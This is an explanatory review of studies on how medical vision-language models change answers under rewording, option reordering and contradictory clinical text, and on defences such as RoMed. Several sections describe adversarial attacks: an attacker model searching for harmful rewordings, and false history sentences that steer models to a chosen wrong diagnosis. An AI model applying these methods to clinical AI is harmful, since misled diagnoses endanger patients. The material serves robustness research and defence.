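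The paper also gives an F1 score for each order, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply that MedGemma raised no false alarms in either order, but found only about 6 of the 50 pneumonias when "No Pneumonia" came last and 25 when it came first. The model therefore called most of the X-rays clear both times. When the researchers asked whether the image contained pneumonia, it was right on 72%.

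Reversing the options doesn't change the wording of the question, so this result measures sensitivity to format rather than to paraphrase. In the mammography study, shuffling the options and adding fillers such as "Not Applicable" changed at least 40% of every model's answers on the screening collection. These changes cut MedGemma's BI-RADS accuracy by 24.8 points, whereas rewording the question cut it by 0.3 points.

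### Stronger models on brain scans

The models in the studies above are small or have open weights. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) included two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*. They used MRI scans of 90 patients with either a glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, or a brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body. Laboratory analysis of the tumour had confirmed each diagnosis. The researchers reworded the prompt once and, in a separate test, swapped the order of the two disease names.

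| Model | Diagnoses changed by rewording (contrast scan / T2 scan) | Diagnoses changed by swapping the order (contrast scan / T2 scan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 8.9% | 5.6% / 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% / 11.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.9% / 5.6% | 14.4% / 16.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 19.3% / 27.8% | 59.1% / 67.8% |

With 90 patients, one percentage point is about one person, so the first three models are too close to rank on rewording. MedGemma-27B is clearly less stable, although Google trained it for medicine. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from medical training among 16 text-only models.

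A changed diagnosis was often an improvement. On the T2 scans, GPT-5.4 changed 18 answers across the two tests, 14 of them from wrong to right. The original prompt was therefore a bad one for this model, and a hospital that tested only that prompt would not have known.

### Four clinical wordings and Fleiss' kappa

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half normal and half showing one of five abnormalities. Each prompt combined an X-ray with clinical text about the patient, and the model had to say whether there was an abnormality. The researchers worded this request in four styles: a plain question, a role-play instruction, a formal radiology consultation and a checklist.

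They measured agreement among the answers using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic designed for several people rating the same cases. Here the four wordings take the place of the raters and form six pairs. If all four produce the same answer for an X-ray, all six pairs agree. If the split is three to one, three pairs agree, and if it is two to two, two pairs agree. The observed agreement P is the share of agreeing pairs, averaged over all the X-rays.

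Some agreement would occur by chance. If a share p of all answers is "yes", two unrelated answers match with probability Pe = p² + (1 − p)². Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

The agreement score is 1 when a model's answers to different wordings always match and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance. Restrepo and colleagues calculated it in two settings, one where the prompt contained only the clinical text and one where it could also include irrelevant earlier reports on the patient. The two settings also used different templates, so a model's two scores are not comparable.

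| Model | Kappa, clinical text only | Kappa, with earlier reports | Accuracy, matching text | Accuracy, conflicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.96 | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 83% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 81% | 20% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 76% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.23 | 78% | 20% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.05 | 0.24 | 66% | – |

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the share of pairs that disagree, which is closer to a flip rate. This share is (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p), which is never more than (1 − κ)/2. GPT-5 therefore gave different answers to two wordings on at most 12.4% of X-rays in the first setting and 2.7% in the second. For Janus-Pro in the first setting, the limit is 48%, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

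GPT-5's 12.4% may overstate its sensitivity to wording. The researchers switched off random variation in the open models' answers but could not do so for GPT-5, so some of the disagreement among its four answers might have appeared even with identical wording. The four requests also may not be strict paraphrases, because the paper describes a role-play version that tells the model to prioritise the image over the text, and that version may be one of the four.

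In the first setting, Qwen2-VL-7B was the exception among the small open models, giving steadier answers than all seven other models, including both commercial ones. But its steady answers came from the text, since it scored 80% when given the text alone and only 50%, the same as guessing, when given the X-ray alone.

### When the text contradicts the X-ray

Restrepo and colleagues tested whether the models followed the image or the text by pairing each X-ray with the clinical text of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. A normal X-ray, for example, might come with a history of fluid around the lung. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. Checking whether the models' answers agreed across different wordings had not revealed this problem.

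A model that ignored the X-ray would get almost exactly these scores. Both models were right 83% of the time from the text alone, so when the text is swapped for that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, a model that follows the text will be right only in the other 17% of cases. The researchers also kept the text and swapped in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis, and both models still gave the answer that fitted the text 82% of the time.

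GPT-5 scored 67% and Gemini 3 Pro 68% without any text, so the models could read the X-rays to some extent. Their reliance on the text may still be defensible, because a reader who is right 67% of the time from the image should usually trust a text that is right 83% of the time. Trusting the text is reasonable when the records are correct, but it fails when someone attaches the wrong patient's report or alters it on purpose. A careful radiologist would point out the contradiction, but the test allowed only "yes" or "no" answers.

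Telling the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference. Irrelevant text reduced their accuracy much less. Adding five earlier reports on subjects such as a knee or a wrist lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84% and LLaVA-1.5's from 79% to 66%.

Two later benchmarks support the main result. In *ModaLens* (2026), replacing the X-ray changed the answer in 10.3% of cases when the prompt contained no report and in 1.4% when it contained one. When standard clinical phrases of the same length took the report's place, the rate was 7.1%, so most of the effect came from the report's content and the rest from the extra text.

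*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice of 12 labels for each X-ray. On average, a misleading preliminary note overturned 78% of the answers that a model had got right from the image alone, and 85% of the new answers were the finding that the note implied. Misleading images also overturned answers, but fewer than a fifth of those errors matched the finding that the image was meant to suggest, so text is the better tool for an attacker who wants a particular wrong diagnosis.

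The models in *MC-CXR* had low baseline accuracy. GPT-5.5 identified the right finding from the image in only 30% of the 240 cases, so some of the answers it later changed may have been lucky guesses. In a small pilot, a prompt that warned GPT-5.5 about possible conflicts reduced the number of answers it changed. This differs from Restrepo and colleagues' result with GPT-5, but the two studies used different instructions and models.

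### The models of late 2026

No paraphrase test on medical images seems to exist yet for the models current in late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The newest commercial models tested this way are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Research on the later models has looked at related weaknesses.

In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) tested whether naming a finding in the question is enough to make a model report it. Gurram used software to paint over 219 lesions in colonoscopy images, X-rays and other scans, then asked the models questions such as "Is there a polyp?" Nine commercial models reported the erased lesion in 41% to 62% of cases. The rate was lowest for Gemini 4 Argon, 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

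The erasing was imperfect. Two trainee doctors who read a sample of the edited images still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings. Most of those readings were of images from outside colonoscopy, but the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps on the colonoscopy images. On unedited images with no lesion, where imperfect erasing could not affect the result, the nine models reported the finding named in the question 9% to 31% of the time.

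Gurram also tested three of the models under settings including a more cautious prompt, solved examples and more time to reason. The models still reported 37% to 66% of the erased lesions. The problem therefore persists across prompts, but these percentages aren't flip rates, because individual answers can change while the overall percentage stays steady, just as they can when accuracy is steady.

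Format still matters for recent models. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, put six difficult cases to seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open-ended question. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed in one format and failed in the other. The researchers ran each version once and had seen systems change their answers to an identical case on different dates, so format may not explain all 16 differences.

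Another of their cases paired a correct image with a false history. All seven systems chose the right option, but three had misread the image. Misleading context can also be visual. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) found that adding X-rays that did not match a clinical photograph generally led GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 to describe more abnormalities that the photograph did not show.

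### Has scale solved the problem or moved it?

Scale may be making models less sensitive to paraphrase, but differences in training must matter as well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed far fewer brain diagnoses than MedGemma-27B, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to perfect agreement in one of Restrepo and colleagues' two settings. However, Qwen3-VL-32B was about as steady as the commercial models, although it is only slightly larger than MedGemma-27B.

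The high kappa scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because the prompts contained clinical text from which GPT-5 could get 83% of the answers right without the X-ray. If the text settles the answer, phrasing the request as a question or a checklist makes little difference. Restrepo and colleagues don't report kappa for the X-ray alone, which would show how much of the agreement remains without the text. The brain scan prompts included no report, so the 3% to 11% of diagnoses that changed is a better guide to how wording affects a strong model's reading of an image, although that figure comes from a single rewording and an attacker could try many.

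The larger models were steadier under rewording than the smaller ones, but just as dependent on what the text said. All eight models in Restrepo and colleagues' test scored between 17% and 34% with conflicting text. The smaller models were vulnerable to both rewording and misleading context, so scale did not move the weakness from one to the other, although the commercial models' results alone would fit that reading.

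Gurram's results suggest that scale alone won't remove that dependence. One of his measures is how often a model stops reporting a lesion after it is edited out of the image, minus how often the model stops reporting it after a similar edit elsewhere in the image. Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, both scored 34 points. After Gurram trained the small model on edited images, it scored 76, ahead of all nine commercial models. However, in a new set of X-rays, it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax, a condition that was rare in its training data.

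An attacker would therefore probably have more success with a frontier model by adding a false sentence to the patient's history than by searching for a paraphrase that causes a wrong answer. But a clinician or a program can catch the false sentence more easily, by comparing it with the original record.

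## An attack on ultrasound models written by another AI

In most tests so far, researchers wrote the rewordings in advance and gave every model the same ones. Medghalchi and colleagues came closer to a real attack in March 2026, when they had a language model rewrite multiple-choice questions about ultrasound images to try to make medical VLMs answer wrongly.

The attacking model changes questions in two ways. A "humanized" rewrite rewords the question to read like a routine clinical message, so "Which of the following best describes the lesion in this breast ultrasound?" might become "breast US, what's the lesion?" A minimal edit keeps almost all of the original wording but introduces a small change, such as a misspelling or an abbreviation. The paper's abstract reports realistic gaps in the robustness of leading medical VLMs but gives no success rates.

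### How the search works

The objective extends the margin for yes/no questions to several options. Let z(a, q′) be the score that the target model gives to option a when the question has the wording q′, and let y be the correct option. Then

M(q′) = z(y, q′) − the highest z(a, q′) among the other options.

As with yes/no questions, the attacker looks for a wording that makes M negative, under the constraint that the correct option stays the same.

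According to Applied AI Digest (2026), an apparently machine-written summary of the paper, this margin also guides the search. The attacking model proposes edits, the target answers each version, and the search builds on the wordings that lowered the margin most, while sometimes returning to ones it has tried less often. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, can combine edits that do little damage alone. For instance, a synonym might cut M from 2 to 1.2, and a change of word order might then push it below zero. The search is harder for an attacker who sees only the chosen letter, because an edit that nearly worked looks the same as one that did nothing.

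The digest lists MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-7B and QoQ-Med-7B as the targets and U2-BENCH as the source of the questions. *U2-BENCH* (Le, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,241 ultrasound cases from 15 regions of the body.

Medghalchi and colleagues also studied how the target model's confidence relates to the attack's success. The abstract doesn't give the result, but the digest describes low-confidence answers as the most vulnerable. That would fit the chest X-ray results, where answers with small margins flipped most often. But an attack on a low-confidence answer may just replace one guess with another. The model's confidence in its new answer also matters, because a doctor is more likely to question a tentative answer. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), a study of attacks on text-only AI agents, therefore measures both how often the agents give wrong answers and how confident they are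 in them.

### MedFuzz, a text-only predecessor

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) had already used one language model to mislead another about medicine. Its method is based on fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it unexpected input until something breaks. The study used 1,181 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam. MedFuzz adds details about the patient to a question, such as occupation, habits or country of origin, rather than paraphrasing it. These details should leave the correct answer unchanged but might appeal to a stereotype or a medical misconception.

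GPT-4 was the attacker. For each question, it received the correct answer, the target's reasoning and the target's confidence in each option on a scale from 1 to 5. If the target still answered correctly, GPT-4 explained why the attempt had failed and planned the next one. The target answered each version in a new session, with no record of earlier ones. The search stopped at the first wrong answer or after five attempts.

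Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* page gives the accuracy of seven models after up to four attack attempts. The researchers attacked only questions that a model had answered correctly, so the fall in accuracy is also roughly the share of correct answers that each model lost.

| Target model | Accuracy before | After one attempt | After four attempts | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% | 29% |
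| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% | 24% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.9% | 66.4% | 48.4% | 38% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% | 49% |
| Medllama3-v20 | 59.0% | 42.7% | 28.8% | 51% |
| Meditron-70B | 47.7% | 29.5% | 13.4% | 72% |

Microsoft Research describes GPT-4 and Claude as still comparable to humans after the attacks, but both then score at least 10 points below the human average of 76.6%. That average comes from the ordinary exam, and nobody measured how well people do on the altered questions.

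Ness and colleagues saw diminishing returns from further attempts and took this as a sign that accuracy was settling at a new level. The drops do get smaller for most of the models, but GPT-4 lost 6.9 points on the fourth attempt, more than on the second and third combined, so its accuracy might have kept falling.

### How much of the damage is chance?

Meditron's 13.4% is well below the 25% a model would get by guessing among four options. This is possible because a wrong answer at any attempt counts as a failure. A model that guessed every time would start at 25% and end at about 0.1% after four attempts, even if the rewrites had no effect. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so repeated asking alone may have caused part of each drop.

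Ness and colleagues devised a test for this problem. They take a successful attack and have GPT-4 write harmless versions of the added text with the same grammar and number of words. For example, "His parents are immigrants from a region where HbC is more prevalent" becomes a sentence about researchers in a region with more malaria. They compare how far each version shifts the target's probability of answering correctly. The p-value is the share of harmless versions that shift it at least as far as the attack did.

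They applied the test to four cases that doctors on the team had chosen, using 30 harmless versions for each. In one case, none of the 30 matched the attack, which gives a p-value below 1/30. The other three results were not statistically significant. A standard correction for testing four cases lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Even the best result would miss that threshold, and 30 versions are too few to show a p-value that low.

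A later study suggests that chance explains only part of the measured attack success. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) added false cues to medical questions and tested models including GPT-5.4. The models chose the wrong answer suggested by the cue far more often than they chose it without the cue. Tests of ultrasound attacks need the same control, which measures how often a model gives the target wrong answer without the attack.

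### Does a stronger attacker do better?

Ness and colleagues write that the attacker has to be "smart enough" to mislead a model within the rules, but they used only GPT-4, so they could not compare attackers. Medghalchi and colleagues compared attackers of different capacity, but they do not report in their abstract which did best.

The comparison would be hard to interpret in any case. A more capable model should be better at finding damaging wordings and at following the instruction to keep the meaning. A weaker model may change the question by accident, and the changed answer would then count as a success, so a small attacker could have the higher success rate because it writes worse paraphrases. The success rates become comparable only after the invalid rewrites are removed from both.

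### When a changed answer is the question's fault

Typos usually leave the correct answer unchanged, since "leison" almost certainly means "lesion". The meaning of shorthand depends more on context. "PE?" typed beside an ultrasound of the heart could refer to a pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) or to signs of a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), and the correct answer may be "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

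Multiple-choice options make many vague questions answerable. "What's this?" is clear enough if the image shows a single lesion and the options are "benign" and "malignant". But if the image shows two lesions and the rewrite has dropped the word that distinguished them, there may be no single right answer.

MedFuzz shows how difficult it is to stop an attacker model from adding real evidence for a wrong answer, even with explicit rules against it. In the case with the lowest p-value, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease, and his blood sample contains the curved cells that point to it. GPT-4, the attacker, added that his parents came from a region where HbC, another inherited variant of haemoglobin, is more common, and that his sibling had alpha-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. GPT-3.5 then changed its answer to HbC. The original answer is still the best one, but ancestry and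 family history are real evidence about inherited disease, and Ness and colleagues acknowledge that these details make the wrong options more likely. The question also refers to a picture of the boy's haemoglobin test, which a text-only model never receives.

The doctors debated a similar case, a woman with aching bones and high blood calcium. When the attacker added a family history of sickle cell disease, GPT-3.5 changed its prediction of what her hip X-ray would show. The doctors thought a clinician should treat such a history as a reason to order a test, not as a substitute for its result. That is sound advice for practice, but someone answering an exam question has to choose the most likely answer and can't order another test.

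*MedMKEB* (2025), a benchmark for correcting what medical models have learned, uses a looser standard for which changes preserve meaning. It allows vague qualifiers, misleading context and even incorrect descriptions of symptoms, provided the correct answer stays the same. But an incorrect symptom changes the evidence, so a careful doctor who believed it might change their answer too.

### The case for testing messy questions anyway

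The main justification for such attacks is that clinicians do write this way. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that abbreviations, shorthand, formatting and patterns of negation can vary without changing the meaning. Microsoft Research makes the broader point that an exam question has one correct answer and provides accurate, sufficient information, while none of this is guaranteed in a clinic. A doctor might also give the AI everything known about a patient, including social details that an exam would leave out. This matters for image models too, because Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, found that these models tend to follow clinical details in the prompt whether or not the details are accurate.

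This is a good reason to include messy questions in a test, but it doesn't settle how to score them. The best response to an ambiguous question is often to ask what the doctor meant, but a multiple-choice test doesn't let the model do that. A fall in accuracy therefore combines errors from misreading clear questions with errors from guessing at unclear ones.

Clinicians could help separate model errors from faulty questions. Researchers would show them the image and the rewritten question, without the original wording, and ask for an answer. If the clinicians agree on the original answer, the model was wrong to change its answer. If they disagree with each other, the rewritten question is faulty, and a better measure is whether a model asks for clarification or at least states how it read the question. The doctors who worked on MedFuzz reviewed attacks for validity, but only the top ten from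 one run, as ranked by GPT-4.

### What a search finds that a benchmark misses

A search adapts the wording to the model under attack. The models that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested mostly changed their answers on different questions, so a fixed set of paraphrases can easily miss the one that makes a given model fail. A search comes closer to finding the maximum error, while a benchmark with a few paraphrases better estimates the average.

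However, a search finds mistakes in the check on meaning just as well as it finds mistakes in the model. Suppose that 5% of the rewrites that pass the check have changed the correct answer. In a fixed benchmark, a perfect model would change its answer on 5% of pairs. But an attacker with five independent attempts per question would hit at least one faulty rewrite on 23% of questions, and the perfect model would appear to fail on each of those questions. The search stops at the first changed answer, whatever caused it, so a 23% success rate could come from a fragile model or a faulty check.

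Reviewing the results of a search is at least quick, because clinicians need to read only the one successful rewrite for each question.

### What an attacker would need in a hospital

Each of these experiments gives the attacker things that a real one would have to obtain, and repeated queries are the most conspicuous of these. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, which alters images to mislead medical models, notes that defenders can often detect text attacks by logging the input, though logging won't catch a search run on a private copy of the model.

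Attacks that add content may not need feedback from the target model. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* adds a truthful sentence to the material an AI agent reads. In one version, the attacker tests up to ten candidate sentences on the target. In another, the attacker chooses a sentence without feedback, and it still causes substantial errors in both commercial and open models. A sentence that suggests a wrong conclusion can mislead many models in the same way. Paraphrases probably transfer less well, because they exploit quirks of a particular model.

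The experiments also give the attacker the correct answer. A real attacker could get it from a radiologist's report or a biopsy, but may not need it. If a model is right 90% of the time, an attacker who makes it change its answer to a yes/no question will usually make it wrong. Someone who wants a particular diagnosis, for instance to support an insurance claim, only needs to know which answer to aim for.

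It is harder to explain why anyone would carry out this attack. The clinician usually has the most control over the wording, and wants the right answer. But a clinician who doubts the model's answer may rephrase the question until the reply fits what they already believe. This is the same search, done without malice, with the clinician's hunch as the objective and the model's replies as feedback. If the hunch is wrong, the clinician ends up with a wrong answer that appears to be independently confirmed.

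A doctor who reads only the model's explanation could also miss what changed its answer. When MedFuzz made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 change an answer, 10% to 20% of the explanations mentioned none of the added details, and most left out at least one.

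## RoMed: training a model on reworded questions

One way to defend a medical VLM against rewording is to train it on reworded questions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing or Guessing?* with RoMed, a set of 144,000 questions about CT, MRI, X-ray and pathology images. After training, their model answered many more reworded questions correctly. It may still fail if an attacker searches for wordings that cause errors, because the training used only wordings that other AI models had written in advance.

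### Three kinds of training

Data augmentation adds paraphrased questions to the training data, each with the correct answer. Consistency training penalises the model for answering two paraphrases of the same question differently. Adversarial training searches for the paraphrase that most worsens the current model's performance, trains on it, and searches again as the model changes.

Suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 95% for three wordings of the question and 20% for a fourth. The usual training loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.05 for each of the first three wordings and 1.61 for the fourth. Augmentation lowers the average loss, 0.44, but only if the training data include the fourth wording. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss, 1.61. Consistency training narrows the gap between 95% and 20%,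 but the gap would also close if the model became equally wrong on all four wordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan encountered this problem with MedGemma and had to reward correct answers as well.

The standard formula for adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E_(x, y)∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

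Here x is an input such as an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution of such pairs. E means the average over D. The model's parameters are θ, L is the loss, and δ is the attacker's change to the input, chosen from an allowed set S. The term inside the brackets is the largest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change. The developer picks the parameters that minimise the average of these worst losses.

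With paraphrases, the image x stays the same and the attacker picks a wording q′ from P(q), the strict paraphrases of the question q:

min over θ of E_(x, q, y)∼D [ max over q′ in P(q) of L(θ, x, q′, y) ].

Replacing the inner maximum with an average over a few ready-made paraphrases turns this into augmentation.

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum for images by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and moving the result back inside S whenever it leaves. They then train on the altered image. If the final loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can fool the model. A loss that small is hard to reach in practice. Their networks needed much more capacity than ordinary ones, and the one that classified small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time under the strongest attack.

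### How Jiang and colleagues built RoMed

The original questions come from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, a medical VLM, wrote a caption for each image. HuatuoGPT-o1, a text-only medical model, received the caption, the question and the correct answer, and wrote the reasoning that connected them. GPT-4o used the caption and reasoning to write one variant at each of three levels, together with an answer. For "Is there cardiomegaly?", a word-level variant might ask about an "enlarged heart", a sentence-level variant might be "Does this X-ray show cardiomegaly?", and a meaning-level variant might be "Is the heart bigger than it should be?"

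GPT-4o was also used to check that each variant required the same medical knowledge as the original question and nothing more. This test is looser than two-way entailment, because a question and its reverse require the same knowledge. The published training formula uses the original answer for every variant, so a reversed question that passed the check would teach the model a wrong answer. A reviewer for MICCAI, the medical imaging conference that accepted the paper, raised the dependence on these models. Jiang and colleagues replied that the GPT-4o check corrects errors and that changes to text are relatively reliable. They do not report any review by clinicians.

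### The two losses

One loss trains the right answer on every variant. The model receives the image with the original question q, then with the word-level, sentence-level and meaning-level variants q_w, q_s and q_m. For each version, ℓ adds up minus the log-probability of every token in the correct answer, and the total is

L_answer = ℓ(q) + ℓ(q_w) + ℓ(q_s) + ℓ(q_m).

This is augmentation in the terms above, although Jiang and colleagues call it consistency learning. The formula does not compare the model's answers to different wordings of a question.

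The other loss, a contrastive loss, works on the model's internal representations. The language model produces a list of numbers for each token of the image and question, and averaging these gives one list for the whole input. Cosine similarity then measures how alike two inputs are inside the model. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Let s be the similarity between the original question and one of its variants, and let n_1, n_2 and so on be its similarities with the other questions in the same training batch. The loss for that variant is

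−log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(n_1/τ) + e^(n_2/τ) + …) ],

where τ, the temperature, sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. With τ = 0.1, one other question and both similarities at 0.8, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if s rises to 0.9 and n_1 drops to 0.7. Training therefore pulls the variants of a question together and pushes other questions away. Adding the losses for the three variants gives the contrastive total, and the full objective is the average of that total and L_answer.

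A model can lower the contrastive loss without learning much about wording. All versions of a question share an image, while the other questions in the batch mostly come with different ones, so the image alone is often enough to tell different questions apart. Jiang and colleagues also used a batch size of only 2, on eight graphics cards, so each question may have been contrasted with very few others. Filling a batch with different questions about the same X-ray would make the task harder, because the model would have to separate "Is there a pneumothorax?" from "Is there a fracture?" by their words.

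### What produced the gains

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to two versions of LLaVA-Med, built on the small language models StableLM and Phi-2. The table gives the Phi-2 version's results on reworded questions from each dataset. The scores are recall for open-ended questions (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer) and accuracy for yes/no questions.

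| Training | VQA-RAD (recall / accuracy) | SLAKE (recall / accuracy) | PathVQA (recall / accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-Med | 35.6% / 63.9% | 60.1% / 71.9% | 19.2% / 64.1% |
| Answer loss only | 40.7% / 65.0% | 62.3% / 73.5% | 20.3% / 64.9% |
| Contrastive loss only | 44.5% / 74.6% | 65.1% / 74.6% | 24.6% / 70.0% |
| Both losses | 54.1% / 81.4% | 70.4% / 82.7% | 32.7% / 82.8% |
| Both losses, twice the data | 55.2% / 82.1% | 71.6% / 83.1% | 32.4% / 83.3% |

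On VQA-RAD, the full method raised recall from 35.6% to 54.1% and accuracy on reworded questions from 63.9% to 81.4%. Part of this improvement was general, since accuracy on the original wordings also rose, from 79.8% to 88.2%. The gap between the two accuracies shrank from 15.9 points to 6.8.

The contrastive loss alone added 10.7 points of accuracy on VQA-RAD, compared with 1.1 for the answer loss alone and 17.5 for both together. The contrastive-only version presumably still trained on the answers to the original questions, since the contrastive loss doesn't use answers.

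To show that the gains did not come simply from extra data, Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-Med in the ordinary way on the RoMed training questions. All six scores are identical to those for the answer loss alone. This makes sense if training with the answer loss alone is just data augmentation, but it means that the two comparisons provide only one piece of evidence.

Augmentation helped surprisingly little, given that the same process produced the training and test variants and models usually improve on the style of question they are trained on. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They also took their settings from LLaVA-Med instead of tuning them for each method, so better-tuned augmentation might have narrowed the contrastive method's lead.

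Doubling the training data with more variants at each level raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points and slightly lowered recall on PathVQA. More rewordings of the same kind are therefore unlikely to close the remaining gap.

### Checking the 50% improvement in consistency

In the abstract, Jiang and colleagues report that their method improves answer consistency by 50%. They measure consistency over a cluster, which is an original question together with its variants. If x_i is the score for question i, N is the number of questions in the cluster, μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation, the two measures are

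mean absolute deviation (MAD) = (1/N) · Σ |x_i − μ|

coefficient of variation (CV) = σ/μ · 100%.

With four questions, each scored 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the possible results are:

| Right answers | MAD | CV |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 37.5% | 58% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 37.5% | 173% |
| 0 of 4 | 0% | undefined |

On the reworded VQA-RAD questions, the Phi-2 model's MAD fell by 28%, from 55.8 to 40.4. Across both models and all three datasets, MAD fell by 18% to 28% and CV by 9% to 29%. None of these reductions is close to 50%. The closest figure is the 52% relative increase in recall on VQA-RAD, but recall does not measure consistency.

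If scores lie between 0 and 1, the published formula for MAD cannot give more than 50%, yet five of the six values before training are higher. Jiang and colleagues must have used a different scale or formula from the one they published, so the size of the reduction in MAD is hard to interpret.

CV is also an awkward measure of consistency because it depends on accuracy. If a model goes from one right answer in four to three in four, its answers vary as much as before, but its CV drops from 173% to 58%. MAD doesn't account for accuracy, so a model that gets every wording wrong receives a perfect score.

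*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), a study of general-purpose models, measures consistency and robust accuracy separately. Its consistency score counts a pair of equivalent questions if the model gets both right or both wrong, while its robust accuracy counts only pairs with both right. RoMed's averages only loosely constrain robust accuracy. With four wordings per question and an average accuracy of 81.4%, the model could be right on all four wordings for anywhere from 26% to 81% of the questions. An attacker who could choose among the four wordings would get a wrong answer on the rest.

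### Why a better average may not stop an attacker

Research on robots shows that a model's performance on the worst wording can remain far below its average after augmentation. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, studied a version of π0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Earlier researchers had trained this version on rephrased instructions, which improved its success on naturally worded requests by a fifth. In one task, the robot still succeeded 69% of the time when told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", but only 8% of the time without the word "purple". Watts and Cui were looking for large gaps, so this one is not typical, but an attacker would look for them too.

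Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, compared several kinds of training on text-only models. They used 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, and another AI judged how often the model's response beat one from GPT-4. Their own adversarial method changes the model's internal numbers instead of searching for wordings. It looks for the largest change that barely alters the loss on the right response, treats it as a stand-in for a paraphrase, and trains the model to respond well despite it.

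| Training of Llama-3-8B | Average win rate | Win rate with the worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| Augmentation | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Consistency training | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| Fu and Barez's adversarial method | 15.5% | 2.0% |

Consistency training scored highest on the worst paraphrase and lowest on average, but the differences are too small to rank the methods. In another of Fu and Barez's tests, their own method scored 5.0% on the worst paraphrase with the same base model, so the set-up mattered more than the choice of method. With the best paraphrase, all four versions won between 38% and 50% of the time. None of the methods came close to removing the effect of wording. An artificial change to internal numbers may not correspond to any sentence a person could type, which could explain why training against it helped so little.

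### How far RoMed's results might carry over

The same models wrote RoMed's training and test variants, so LLaVA-Med could have learned to ignore the changes GPT-4o tends to make while still failing on a doctor's shorthand. One MICCAI reviewer asked for tests on other datasets, and another asked for separate results by type of rewording. Jiang and colleagues answered that they had followed LLaVA-Med's choice of datasets and would leave the breakdown to future work. Without that breakdown, nobody can tell whether the method helps with changes of framing, which caused the most flips in one of PSF-Med's breakdowns. Other researchers would struggle to test this, because the conference's page for the paper doesn't link to code or data.

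Jiang and colleagues also did not test the trained model with blank or swapped images, so some of the gain could come from patterns in the questions. Such patterns accounted for most of the pathology model SlideChat's advantage over its base model.

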